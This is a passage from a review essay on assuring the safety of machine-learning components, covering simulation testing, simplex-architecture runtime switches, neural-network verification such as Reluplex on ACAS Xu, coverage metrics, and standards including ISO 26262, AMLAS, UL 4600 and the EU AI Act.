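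The RAND report suggested alternatives including simulators, mathematical models and tests of chosen scenarios, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. Simulators can run on many computers at once, but most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so researchers have developed programs that search for dangerous situations. According to Silva Neto and colleagues, Sun and colleagues used machine learning to select test cases for a self-driving vehicle, which reduced the testing effort by 99% while covering 90% of the safety-critical cases, with 90% confidence. Sun and colleagues also warned that their simulated vehicles were not realistic enough for practical use. Even a method that worked this well would miss one safety-critical case in ten, and it would still take 340 years to do what would otherwise be 34,000 years of testing.

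A guided search is better at finding failures than at measuring how often they occur, because it deliberately runs unrepresentative tests. Testers can correct for this if they know how common each situation is. Suppose a violent gust hits one drone flight in a million, and the drone crashes in 1% of simulated flights with such a gust. Gusts then cause one crash per 100 million flights. By the 96-failure rule, about 10,000 simulated flights with gusts would be enough to estimate the 1% to within a fifth, whereas measuring the crash rate equally well from ordinary flights would take nearly ten billion. But if gusts are ten times as common as testers assumed, so are the crashes they cause. The estimate also leaves out every danger that nobody thought to simulate.

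Testing can still show quickly that a system is not safe enough. Meltz and Guterman ran a ground vehicle along a 100-metre path with obstacles, in simulation and in the real world, and found collisions in nearly 1% of the scenarios. They considered their method only a starting point for assurance.

### Envelopes and trusted controllers

If a conventional device, called a safety envelope, blocks a network's dangerous outputs, engineers do not need to know how often the network goes wrong. Kuutti and colleagues tested this in a simulator with two driving networks, a deep one and a smaller, less capable one. According to Silva Neto and colleagues, the envelope prevented unsafe situations with both but intervened more often with the smaller network. With a good envelope, a poor network therefore reduces performance rather than safety.

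Good envelopes are hard to write. Machin and colleagues developed a method for turning safety requirements into logical rules and applied it to a mobile robot that works alongside people. They could not write rules for some requirements because the robot lacked the data to check them. In physical tests, the robot still violated some of the requirements that did have rules. Critics also object that envelopes restrict a system so much that using AI may bring little benefit.

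The simplex architecture is meant to reduce that loss. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as increasingly important now that controllers use machine learning. An advanced controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the machine. A switch gives control to a simpler controller when the advanced one is about to do something dangerous. Engineers only have to prove that the simpler controller and the switch are safe.

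#### How the switch works

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, used a neural network as the advanced controller. Like Gillula and Tomlin's quadcopter, their system has a safe region, here a set of "recoverable" states, R, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. Let β(s) be the simple controller's command in state s, and f(s, a) the state that follows from command a. R is then the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

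s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

Before carrying out a command from the network, the switch calculates the next state. If that state is in R, the network keeps control. Otherwise the switch discards the command and uses the simple controller's command, which by definition leads to another state in R. A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it, whatever the network does.

One test case was a simulated rover driving to a target among fixed obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 metres per second and it could brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needed 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop. Phan and colleagues added a clearance of 0.2 metres and another centimetre for obstacles that stuck out between two sensors. At full speed, the rover therefore had to stay at least 0.41 metres from every obstacle. If it is 0.45 metres from one and the network's command is to continue at full speed, it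 would be 0.37 metres away a tenth of a second later. The switch therefore makes it brake now, and it stops 0.25 metres from the obstacle.

The original architecture left the simple controller in charge after a switch, which was safe but could end the mission. In Phan and colleagues' version, the simple controller stops the rover, turns it in a safe direction and drives on slowly enough to stay safe. The network gets control back when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Without this extra distance, control might jump back and forth between the network and the simple controller.

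#### What it costs

The switch took control from the network in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. The simple controller drove the rover for about 71,000 time steps, or roughly 5% of the driving time, judging by the usual length of a run. Phan and colleagues used those periods to retrain the network. While the simple controller drove, a program calculated what the network would have done and penalized it for unsafe commands. They then tested the network without the switch from 1,000 starting points.

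| Retraining updates | Runs with an unsafe command | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The retrained network was safer and performed its task better, which showed that much of the lost performance could be recovered. Continuing the original training for another 3 million steps helped less. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so a new environment would probably need more interventions.

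In a further experiment, Phan and colleagues found a risk in correcting a network while it learns. They trained networks to balance a pendulum upright. When they replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and let the network learn only from the replacement, the finished networks gave unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs. When they instead penalized the unsafe command and ended the attempt safely, the finished networks gave none. The first group's training had never included the bad consequences of its own mistakes. By the 3/r rule, zero failures in 1,000 runs shows only that fewer than about 0.3% of runs would contain an unsafe command, so the second group would still need a switch.

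Later designs have reduced the loss in other ways. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports simulations of a microgrid, a small local electricity network. The switch intervened only shortly before a violation became unavoidable, even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs. For cars, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a switch that repeatedly calculates every position the car could soon reach. It gives control to the safe controller if any of those positions overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

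#### What the fallback needs

The need for a safe fallback may be a bigger problem than performance. A rover can stop, but an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues' other main test case, cannot remove insulin from a patient, and its simple controller can only turn off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately used a badly trained network, which gave unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. However, their definition of a recoverable state covers only dangerously low blood sugar. The proof therefore does not rule out blood sugar rising too high while the pump is off, although the network's training also penalized high values.

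*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. Its switch checks during operation whether the fallback would keep the system safe, so the fallback can be a neural network. In simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the aircraft version required hundreds of gigabytes of lookup tables, according to Silva Neto and colleagues. The same storage problem led the designers of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system to use neural networks.

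The guarantee also depends on the sensors. Phan and colleagues assumed that the rover knew its exact state, but in the Tesla crash of 2016 the emergency braking did not identify the truck. A switch that receives the same wrong information as the network will not intervene. The guarantee is therefore most convincing where a system can measure distances reliably without recognizing objects. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same basic idea for systems built around general-purpose models, where a verified controller would take over when nobody can justify leaving the learned one in charge.

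### Proving what a network will do

A verifier checks a requirement such as "the output never exceeds 0.75" by searching for an input that breaks it. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the requirement holds.

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early method for verifying neural networks in 2010. Katz, Barrett and colleagues write in *Reluplex* (2017) that earlier specialized tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The difficulty comes from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Everything else in such a network is multiplication and addition, which standard methods handle easily.

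#### A proof by splitting

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two units, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The second unit outputs zero up to x = 0.5, so y = x. Above that, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, but a verifier has to determine this without being given the derivation.

The quickest method calculates limits for each unit separately. ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least 0, so y is at most 1. This limit is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 0.75, because it combines the first unit's value at x = 1 with the second unit's value at x = 0.5 or below, and no single input produces both. Splitting the range of x into smaller pieces reduces the error.

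| Range of x | ReLU(x) at most | ReLU(x − 0.5) at least | y at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The first split, at 0.5, proves the claim for the lower half but not the upper half. A second split, at 0.75, leaves three pieces, each with a limit of 0.75 or less, which completes the proof. A stricter requirement takes more pieces. In the upper half, a piece of width w gives a limit of 0.5 + w, so proving y ≤ 0.51 would take 50 pieces there.

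Splitting inputs works reasonably well when a network has few of them. Dividing each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 combinations. But a small photograph has about 150,000 colour values, and splitting each in two would give 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on whether a unit is on or off instead. In the example, y is exactly 0.5 if the second unit is on, and y = x if it is off.

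In the second case, a verifier that uses only the fact that x lies between 0 and 1 will give 1 as the upper limit for y. It must also use the condition that the unit is off only when x ≤ 0.5. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how a method called β-CROWN does this by adding a multiple of the condition to the calculation. When x ≤ 0.5, the expression x − β(x − 0.5) is at least as large as x for any positive β. With β = 1 it equals 0.5 for every x, so y cannot exceed 0.5. Together, the two cases give the exact answer, which no number of input splits could do with separate limits for each unit.

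The number of cases can still double with every unit, and Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete. This means no known method solves every instance efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, although typical instances can be easier than the worst case.

#### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues based their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. The method is unrelated to the simplex architecture. Reluplex avoids splits where possible. It keeps one variable for each unit's input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from what the unit would compute from the input.

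Their example amounts to checking whether the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can give an output between 0.5 and 1 for an input between 0 and 1. All the variables start at zero.

1. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5.
2. The outputs of the two units must add up to 0.5, so it raises the first to 0.5.
3. That unit now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, so the program raises the number going in to 0.5.
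4. The input x must then also be 0.5. The second unit receives −0.5 and correctly gives 0.

All the values now agree, and the answer is x = 0.5. The program reached it without splitting the problem into separate cases. In practice, it splits a unit into cases only after five failed repairs.

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others, though the difficulty varied between cases.

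| Requirement | Networks | Result | Average time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 2.7 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 40 minutes |
| No "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 11 minutes |
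| "Strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |

The times leave out the networks that got no answer. For the first requirement, the program needed an average of about 37,000 splits for each network it settled, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states.

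The researchers had expected the second requirement to hold, but the verifier found inputs that violated it in 35 networks. They then judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. They may well be right, but this judgement was a matter of validation, and a proof could not have settled it.

Katz and colleagues also note that their program rounds numbers, which "does not guarantee soundness". They measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it became too large. This makes a false proof unlikely, but a strict regulator might still want a verifier that rules one out.

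#### How far verification has come

These proofs also concern only a single piece of advice, whereas a collision depends on a long sequence of advice and movements. Clavière and colleagues addressed this for a modified ACAS Xu by calculating a region that is guaranteed to contain every state the aircraft could reach. Silva Neto and colleagues report that the method proved 98.8% of the tested settings safe. The other 1.2% were not necessarily dangerous, because the calculated region is larger than the true one and can include dangerous states the aircraft would never reach. For a safety case, engineers would still have to analyse those settings further or add a safeguard for them. *Closing the Loop* continues this research by applying splitting to networks that control a machine through repeated steps.

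Verifiers have also improved for single networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the worst possible output and can stop when the two are close enough. In the small example above, the first proof showed that y is at most 0.75, and trying x = 0.6 shows that y can reach 0.5, so the true maximum lies between these figures. An engineer who needs only y ≤ 0.8 can stop there. Li and colleagues report much faster results than an older exact method on handwritten digits and small photographs.

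They also write that current methods must still trade scale against completeness, the guarantee of eventually reaching an answer. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search that still grows exponentially, which verifiers control with rules of thumb about where to split. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a method for verifying that a network gives the same answer when a few pixels change by any amount. A 784-pixel image contains about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels, too many to check one at a time, so the method checks many sets together. The researchers tested it on networks with at most thousands of units and leave language models to future work.

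In about 15 years, the networks that researchers can verify grew from 20 units to thousands. Mathematical proofs can now form a substantial part of the safety case for a small network with a few measured inputs, like those in ACAS Xu. For a pedestrian detector, the obstacles include both the network's size and the narrow scope of each proof. Researchers can prove that small changes to a particular photograph will not alter the network's answer, but the next photograph needs its own proof.

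### Looking inside the network

Engineers who cannot prove enough about a network can still examine it, for example by measuring how thoroughly a set of tests exercises its units. The simplest measure is the share of units that at least one test activates. DeepXplore, a tool that Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this measure and searches for inputs that activate new units. It also runs several networks built for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree, so nobody has to label the correct answers. Silva Neto and colleagues report that DeepXplore found failures in unusual cases, and that accuracy rose by 3% after the researchers used the results to improve the networks.

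However, tests with high coverage can still miss faults, just as a test of a conventional program can run every line and miss one. Suppose that training leaves the small network above with a wrong weight, so that it computes y = ReLU(x) − 0.5 × ReLU(x − 0.5), and that the output must not exceed 0.6. A test with x = 0.6 activates both units and gives 0.55, so the network passes with 100% coverage. But at x = 1 it gives 0.75, which is over the limit.

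Ma and colleagues responded to this weakness with DeepGauge, which has finer measures. One divides the range of each unit's values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. In the example, a tester would then need inputs near both ends of the range, and the one near the upper end would reveal the fault. DeepGauge covered more critical situations in five image-recognition networks, but Ma and colleagues still thought more criteria were necessary. Coverage helps testers notice what a set of tests has left out, but it does not give a failure rate, and nobody has established how much coverage would be enough for a safety case.

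Explainable AI is meant to help people understand particular answers. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues reviewed the research on self-driving cars in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* and concluded that explanations are fundamental to meeting the requirements for AI in this field. Jia and colleagues studied several types of AI that helped doctors decide when to take an intensive-care patient off a breathing tube. According to Silva Neto and colleagues, Jia's team found that explanations are important for safety but not sufficient to ensure it.

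These conclusions are compatible, because something can be necessary without being enough. Suppose a program recommends removing the patient's breathing tube and explains that the patient's oxygen level is good. The explanation makes it easier for a doctor who knows the oxygen sensor is faulty to reject the advice. But if the program never considers how weak the patient's cough is, its explanation may look reasonable and the patient may still be unable to breathe alone.

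Explanations that come from a second, simpler model have a further problem. Groza and colleagues used approximate rules to describe what a neural network had learned in a tool that diagnoses eye disease. If such rules agree with a network for 98% of patients, they misdescribe it for the other 2%, who may be the unusual patients for whom a doctor most needs help. People can still find a particular flaw in a network without understanding all of it, so some critics cited by Silva Neto and colleagues go too far when they argue that if engineers could properly understand a large network, they could have built a simpler model in the first place. NASA's engineers, for example, traced the roll oscillation in their F-15 mainly to one weight, but that network was tiny, and they already knew from the pilot that something was wrong.

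### The models that researchers chose to study

Working on models that people can read could also have made the problem easier, but most researchers did not do this. Neural networks and deep learning dominate the papers that Silva Neto and colleagues rated highly. Together with reinforcement learning, they account for 62% of these papers, while decision trees account for only two papers. Papers that apply to simple models make up at most 45% of the total, even if every paper about AI or machine learning in general is counted among them. The reviewers consider this concentration a challenge for safety and call for more work on models that are easier to understand.

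Some of the imbalance is reasonable. A short decision tree needs less research because an engineer can check each branch. Nobody has a readable model that finds pedestrians in camera images as well as a deep network does. Decision trees were also a worse substitute for the ACAS Xu table than neural networks were.

Nahata and colleagues trained decision trees to predict risk, using 1,118 hours of driving by 20 automated vehicles, and could trace how much each input contributed to a prediction. Random forests, which combine many trees, predicted the risk better than single trees but are harder for a person to follow. A developer has to decide whether better predictions are worth the extra work of assurance.

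## How did assurance turn into standards and certification?

A company that wants to sell a machine with a learned component has to convince outsiders, such as a regulator or an independent assessor, that the machine is safe. They usually judge a product against a published standard, which records what engineers in a field accept as good practice. For most of this period, engineers had no such agreement about AI. The older standards advised against using AI or set requirements that a neural network could not meet.

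### What the older standards allowed

The software part of IEC 61508 contains tables that rate techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" for each safety integrity level. In the table on software architecture, IEC (1997) made no recommendation either way on "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at level 1 and rated it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post published by Analog Devices, gives much the same advice for the 2010 edition.

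The 1997 wording let developers use a technique that was not recommended if they explained their reasons during safety planning and agreed them with the assessor. The entry also concerned only AI that corrects faults, not a neural network that performs the safety function itself. But a developer who wanted to use such a network still had no recommended way to justify it. Some specialists read the entry more strictly, as a ban. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a chapter for engineering students, writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI.

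The same table recommended a "safety bag" at levels 2 to 4. A safety bag is an independent monitor that keeps the main program from doing anything unsafe, which is also the idea behind a safety envelope. So the standard already included one of the main methods for confining neural networks, although it was written for conventional software.

Lundteigen explains the conflict through properties that IEC 61508 requires of safety software, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The specification matters most, because without one a design fault is hard even to define.

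### What did not fit in the car standard

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, first appeared in 2011. It grades risks from A (lowest) to D (highest), and a higher grade requires more rigorous development. Engineers turn the safety requirements into increasingly detailed specifications, write the software, and then test each level of the software against its specification.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined where machine learning does not fit this scheme. The main problem is that nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. They recommended keeping the requirement for a full specification where one is possible and relaxing it for tasks such as recognizing people. Developers could still write partial specifications for these tasks. For example, if pedestrians must be less than 9 feet tall, a conventional program can reject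 any taller detection.

The standard's software part also lists 75 development techniques, of which 34 apply to individual components. About 40% of those 34 made no sense for a learned component.

| Can developers use it for a neural network? | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Testing values at the edge of the permitted range | It requires only inputs and outputs |
| Yes | Fault injection | Engineers can break connections or change weights |
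| After adapting it | Walk-through, in which reviewers follow the code step by step | The weights are not readable like code |
| No | Never using one variable name for two purposes | A network has no variable names |

Many highly recommended techniques still worked, but mostly at the lower risk grades, so the standard gave the least help where failure would be most dangerous. Salay and colleagues suggest stating the purpose of a technique instead of its details. For example, the rule about variable names is meant to help reviewers understand a program, so the standard could require any accepted method that makes the software clearer. This would leave room for new technology but also leave more to the assessor's judgement.

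Another gap was in the definition of a hazard. ISO 26262 covered harm from malfunctions, but a driver may stop paying attention because an assistance system usually works well. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that can occur even when nothing has broken. In the Tesla crash of 2016, for example, the emergency braking had not been designed to handle crossing traffic.

Some of the recommendations have more support than others. Salay and colleagues propose using two pedestrian detectors, with different models and training data, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This would catch some errors, but not adversarial examples that fool both detectors.

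A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 and proposed additions where it found gaps. It still said that understanding of how to use machine learning safely was "in its infancy".

### Evidence at every stage

Since engineers could not review a network's code, researchers at York proposed reviewing how developers produced the network. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) provided reusable outlines for the argument in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) then set out a full method. AMLAS has six stages, shown here with examples for a pedestrian detector.

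| Stage | What the team does | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines what the detector has to contribute to the car's safety | Hazard analysis and a description of the permitted roads, weather and speeds |
| Requirements | Turns this into measurable requirements for the network | A justification for the required detection distance |
| Data | Specifies, collects and checks the images | A report on missing kinds of people, weather and crossings |
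| Training | Chooses and trains a model | Records of the models tried and their results |
| Verification | Tests the finished model on separate data | Results for each requirement |
| Deployment | Puts the model into the car and checks it there | Tests of the whole car and a plan for monitoring the detector in use |

The team builds the safety case while developing the network, so it can find gaps in the data before spending months on training. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of documentation that the process produces.

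*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS always expresses its safety requirements as performance or robustness. Habli, who helped write AMLAS, had complained a year earlier that technologists reduce safety to robustness. AMLAS is consistent with his complaint as long as each robustness requirement comes from a hazard, which its first two stages are meant to ensure.

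AMLAS covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before delivery. It excludes networks that keep learning in service, like the one in NASA's F-15. It also excludes reinforcement learning, so the best-known process left out a large part of what assurance researchers were studying by 2022.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, used the process by Picardi and colleagues that preceded AMLAS. Their self-driving car has a camera that takes 30 images a second and a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian. One branch of the argument runs as follows:

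1. The car stops at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This claim applies to UK roads in daylight and in varying weather, and it assumes that people cross the road only at crossings.
2. For the car to do this, the detector must identify people on or near the crossing from 50 metres away.
3. For any person, it must miss no more than one image in five, and it must locate them to within 50 centimetres.
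4. To support these claims, the images used to develop the detector must show UK types of crossing, a sufficient range of pedestrians and weather, and people at distances up to those at which the car has to decide.
5. The evidence is an inspection of the images and the detector's results on them.

Each claim supports the one before it, and an assessor can challenge any of them. The limit of one image in five depends on the rest of the car, because the next program in the chain ignores changes that last for only one image. Five images take a sixth of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 2.8 metres.

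#### Where the 50 metres come from

Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car travels at 60 km/h and that comfortable braking reduces its speed by 20 km/h each second. They conclude that it needs about 50 metres to stop. But at that rate the car stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it needs only 25 metres. They seem to have multiplied the three seconds by the full initial speed.

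The mistake is on the safe side, since it gives the car another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at full speed, to react. But the assumed braking rate is rather harsh for "comfortable" braking. At a gentler 3 metres per second squared, the car would need about 46 metres to stop, and a requirement of 50 metres would leave almost no time to react. An assessor would have to ask which braking rate the car will actually use.

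#### What the evidence showed

Gauerhof and colleagues tested the argument on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. They derived 14 requirements for the data and explicitly accepted only two as met, both about the camera. The videos contained no fog, no running pedestrians, no umbrellas and no pelican crossings, a common British type with traffic lights. They also report a lack of people with disabilities and of people with different skin colours. In most images, the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

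The detector performed worst on people who appeared small, such as distant pedestrians. The table gives the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed people over a range of detector settings. A more sensitive setting misses fewer people but produces more false alarms.

| Height of the person in the image (pixels) | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
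| 50–75 | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 200–400 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400–600 | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

The team could not directly test the limit of one missed image in five, but a rough estimate is possible. If the detector missed 46.8% of images independently, it would meet the limit in only 23% of five-image sequences. With a miss rate of 7.5%, it would meet the limit in 95% of them. Real misses are not independent, because whatever hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next. Long runs of misses are therefore more likely than this estimate implies.

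Even the smallest people in the table may appear too large in the image to represent the requirement. If the car's camera has a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away is about 47 pixels high in its 1,280-pixel-wide image, just below the smallest group.

The results for snow show the danger of reading too much into a test set. Among fully visible people in the smallest group, the miss rate in snow was 39.3%, lower than the 46.8% overall. This does not show that snow helps, because the images came from only five locations, most of them from one, and the snow was lying on the ground rather than falling.

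Gauerhof and colleagues suggest collecting more images and creating artificial ones for missing conditions. Another option would be to change the car's task by limiting its speed to 30 km/h. Gentle braking would then take about 12 metres instead of 46, and a person at that distance would be nearly 200 pixels high, a size at which the detector did much better. The detector would still miss too many people, but the example shows that the safety argument has to start with the car, because limiting its speed can improve safety more than months of work on the network.

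### A standard that asks for an argument

UL 4600, which the American safety organization UL published in 2020, centres the assessment of autonomous vehicles on a safety case, in which developers must argue that their product is acceptably safe. An assessor checks how thoroughly they have done so. The standard lists many topics to consider but does not prescribe a technology, so a company can use neural networks, conventional software or both.

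Critics object that UL 4600 specifies what developers must argue but not how. Someone building a pedestrian detector would learn from it that they have to justify their training data, but not how many foggy images are enough or which miss rate is acceptable. UL 4600 also limits its own claim, stating in the preface to the 2019 draft that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle".

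The objection is fair, but detailed instructions might not have solved the problem. Nobody knew how many foggy images were enough, so any number in the standard would have been arbitrary. Detailed advice can also quickly become unsuitable when the technology changes, as the techniques in ISO 26262 did. AMLAS supplies some of the missing method, but it does not set an acceptable miss rate either. The more serious weakness is that two companies could present thorough arguments while accepting quite different levels of risk.

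### The newer standards

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a general document, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in a machine that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The second is the easiest to justify under the older standards, because the conventional function can meet the safety requirement.

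TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify a product against it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. Lundteigen, whose chapter cites documents from 2026, treats the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as current and reports that TS 22440 is still in progress.

After TR 5469 was published, it was still an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications, according to Ladkin's commentary on it, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024). *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, finds that developers cannot show that AI meets conventional good practice because the methods for building it are so different, so they need alternative safety arguments. The guidance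 offers ten "pillars" for such arguments, including data, security and human factors, but cautions that following it may not be enough to comply with the law.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses when a field needs guidance before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Such agreement was lacking in 2023, when Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues reported in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that no method for developing AI-based safety-critical systems was generally accepted.

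Railway engineers are moving more cautiously. *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716 that would add guidance on machine learning and examples of its use, but in areas that are not safety-critical. The amendment would encourage experiments but would not provide a way to certify a neural network that operates signals.

### Aviation's missed timetable

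In its first AI roadmap, from 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) aimed for the first approvals by 2025. It planned to begin with systems that assist people, which it calls Level 1, and then move on to systems with more authority. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* describes EASA's concept paper on Level 1 as the agency's first usable guidance for machine learning.

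EASA first proposed general rules on the trustworthiness of AI in November 2025, and only for consultation. It can still approve a single product on special terms, but manufacturers had no general rules to design for by the target date, so the timetable had slipped even for the least ambitious kind of system.

The industry standard that such rules could refer to was also late. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning, but it was still a draft in 2025. Regulators often accept compliance with an industry standard as evidence, so a delay in either the standard or the rules slows the other.

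The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its own roadmap in 2024, which is also a plan rather than a rule. The FAA treats systems that stop learning before delivery separately from those that continue to learn in service, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. Separating the two kinds of system is sensible because a fixed network at least stays the same as the one engineers tested.

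### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns some of this good practice into legal duties. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already requires an outside assessment under EU law, or if it serves one of the purposes listed in the act, for example in hiring, policing or the operation of critical infrastructure.

Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, keep records and technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. They must also achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Much of this resembles the stages of AMLAS. But the act also protects fundamental rights, so it covers an unfair hiring program that endangers nobody physically.

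The act's requirements largely do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, even when their AI is high-risk, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes rules under its existing vehicle and aviation laws. The vehicle rules would therefore matter more for the pedestrian detector than the act itself.

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). One reason for the delay was that the European standards meant to give companies a practical way to comply were not ready.

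Makers of industrial machines face an earlier deadline, January 2027, when the EU's new machinery regulation starts to apply. The regulation explicitly treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component.

### Does following a process make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that these methods and standards make systems safer. Neither Salay and colleagues nor Gauerhof and colleagues measured whether cars developed by their methods have fewer accidents. The 1997 text of IEC 61508 includes a note that choosing the listed techniques does not by itself guarantee the required safety integrity.

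The indirect evidence is more encouraging. Gauerhof and colleagues found important gaps in their data without putting a car on the road. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking before its fatal crash in 2018, and a proper safety case would have required it to justify that decision. Such a review would probably have prevented some dangerous decisions, though we can't tell how many from one crash.

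A direct test would compare companies that follow a process with companies that do not. Suppose the process halves the rate of fatal crashes. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, each group would need to drive far enough to expect about 49 deaths without the process and 24 or 25 with it. At the American death rate of 2013, that is 4.5 billion miles per group. Reported crashes are much more common, so about 26 million miles per group would be enough to detect the same reduction in them.

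Large fleets can cover that distance, but the comparison would still be hard to interpret because companies that adopt a demanding process may also hire better engineers, choose easier roads or test for longer. If a regulator introduced the requirement in some places before others, researchers could more convincingly separate the effect of the process from these other differences.

A process can also produce convincing documents that contain mistakes. The 50-metre requirement came from safety specialists, who explained their reasoning clearly and presented it at a computer safety conference. Their explanation let a reader find the error in the braking distance, but someone still had to redo the calculation.

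## How did alignment research and safety engineering develop apart, and where do they now meet?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Their work developed alongside engineering research on assurance, but with its own founding papers and meeting places and a different idea of what could go wrong. The two groups had little contact for about thirty years. That began to change in 2024, when some alignment researchers turned to the safety case because companies and governments needed a way to argue that general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, were safe enough to release.

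### From Asimov's law to a research agenda

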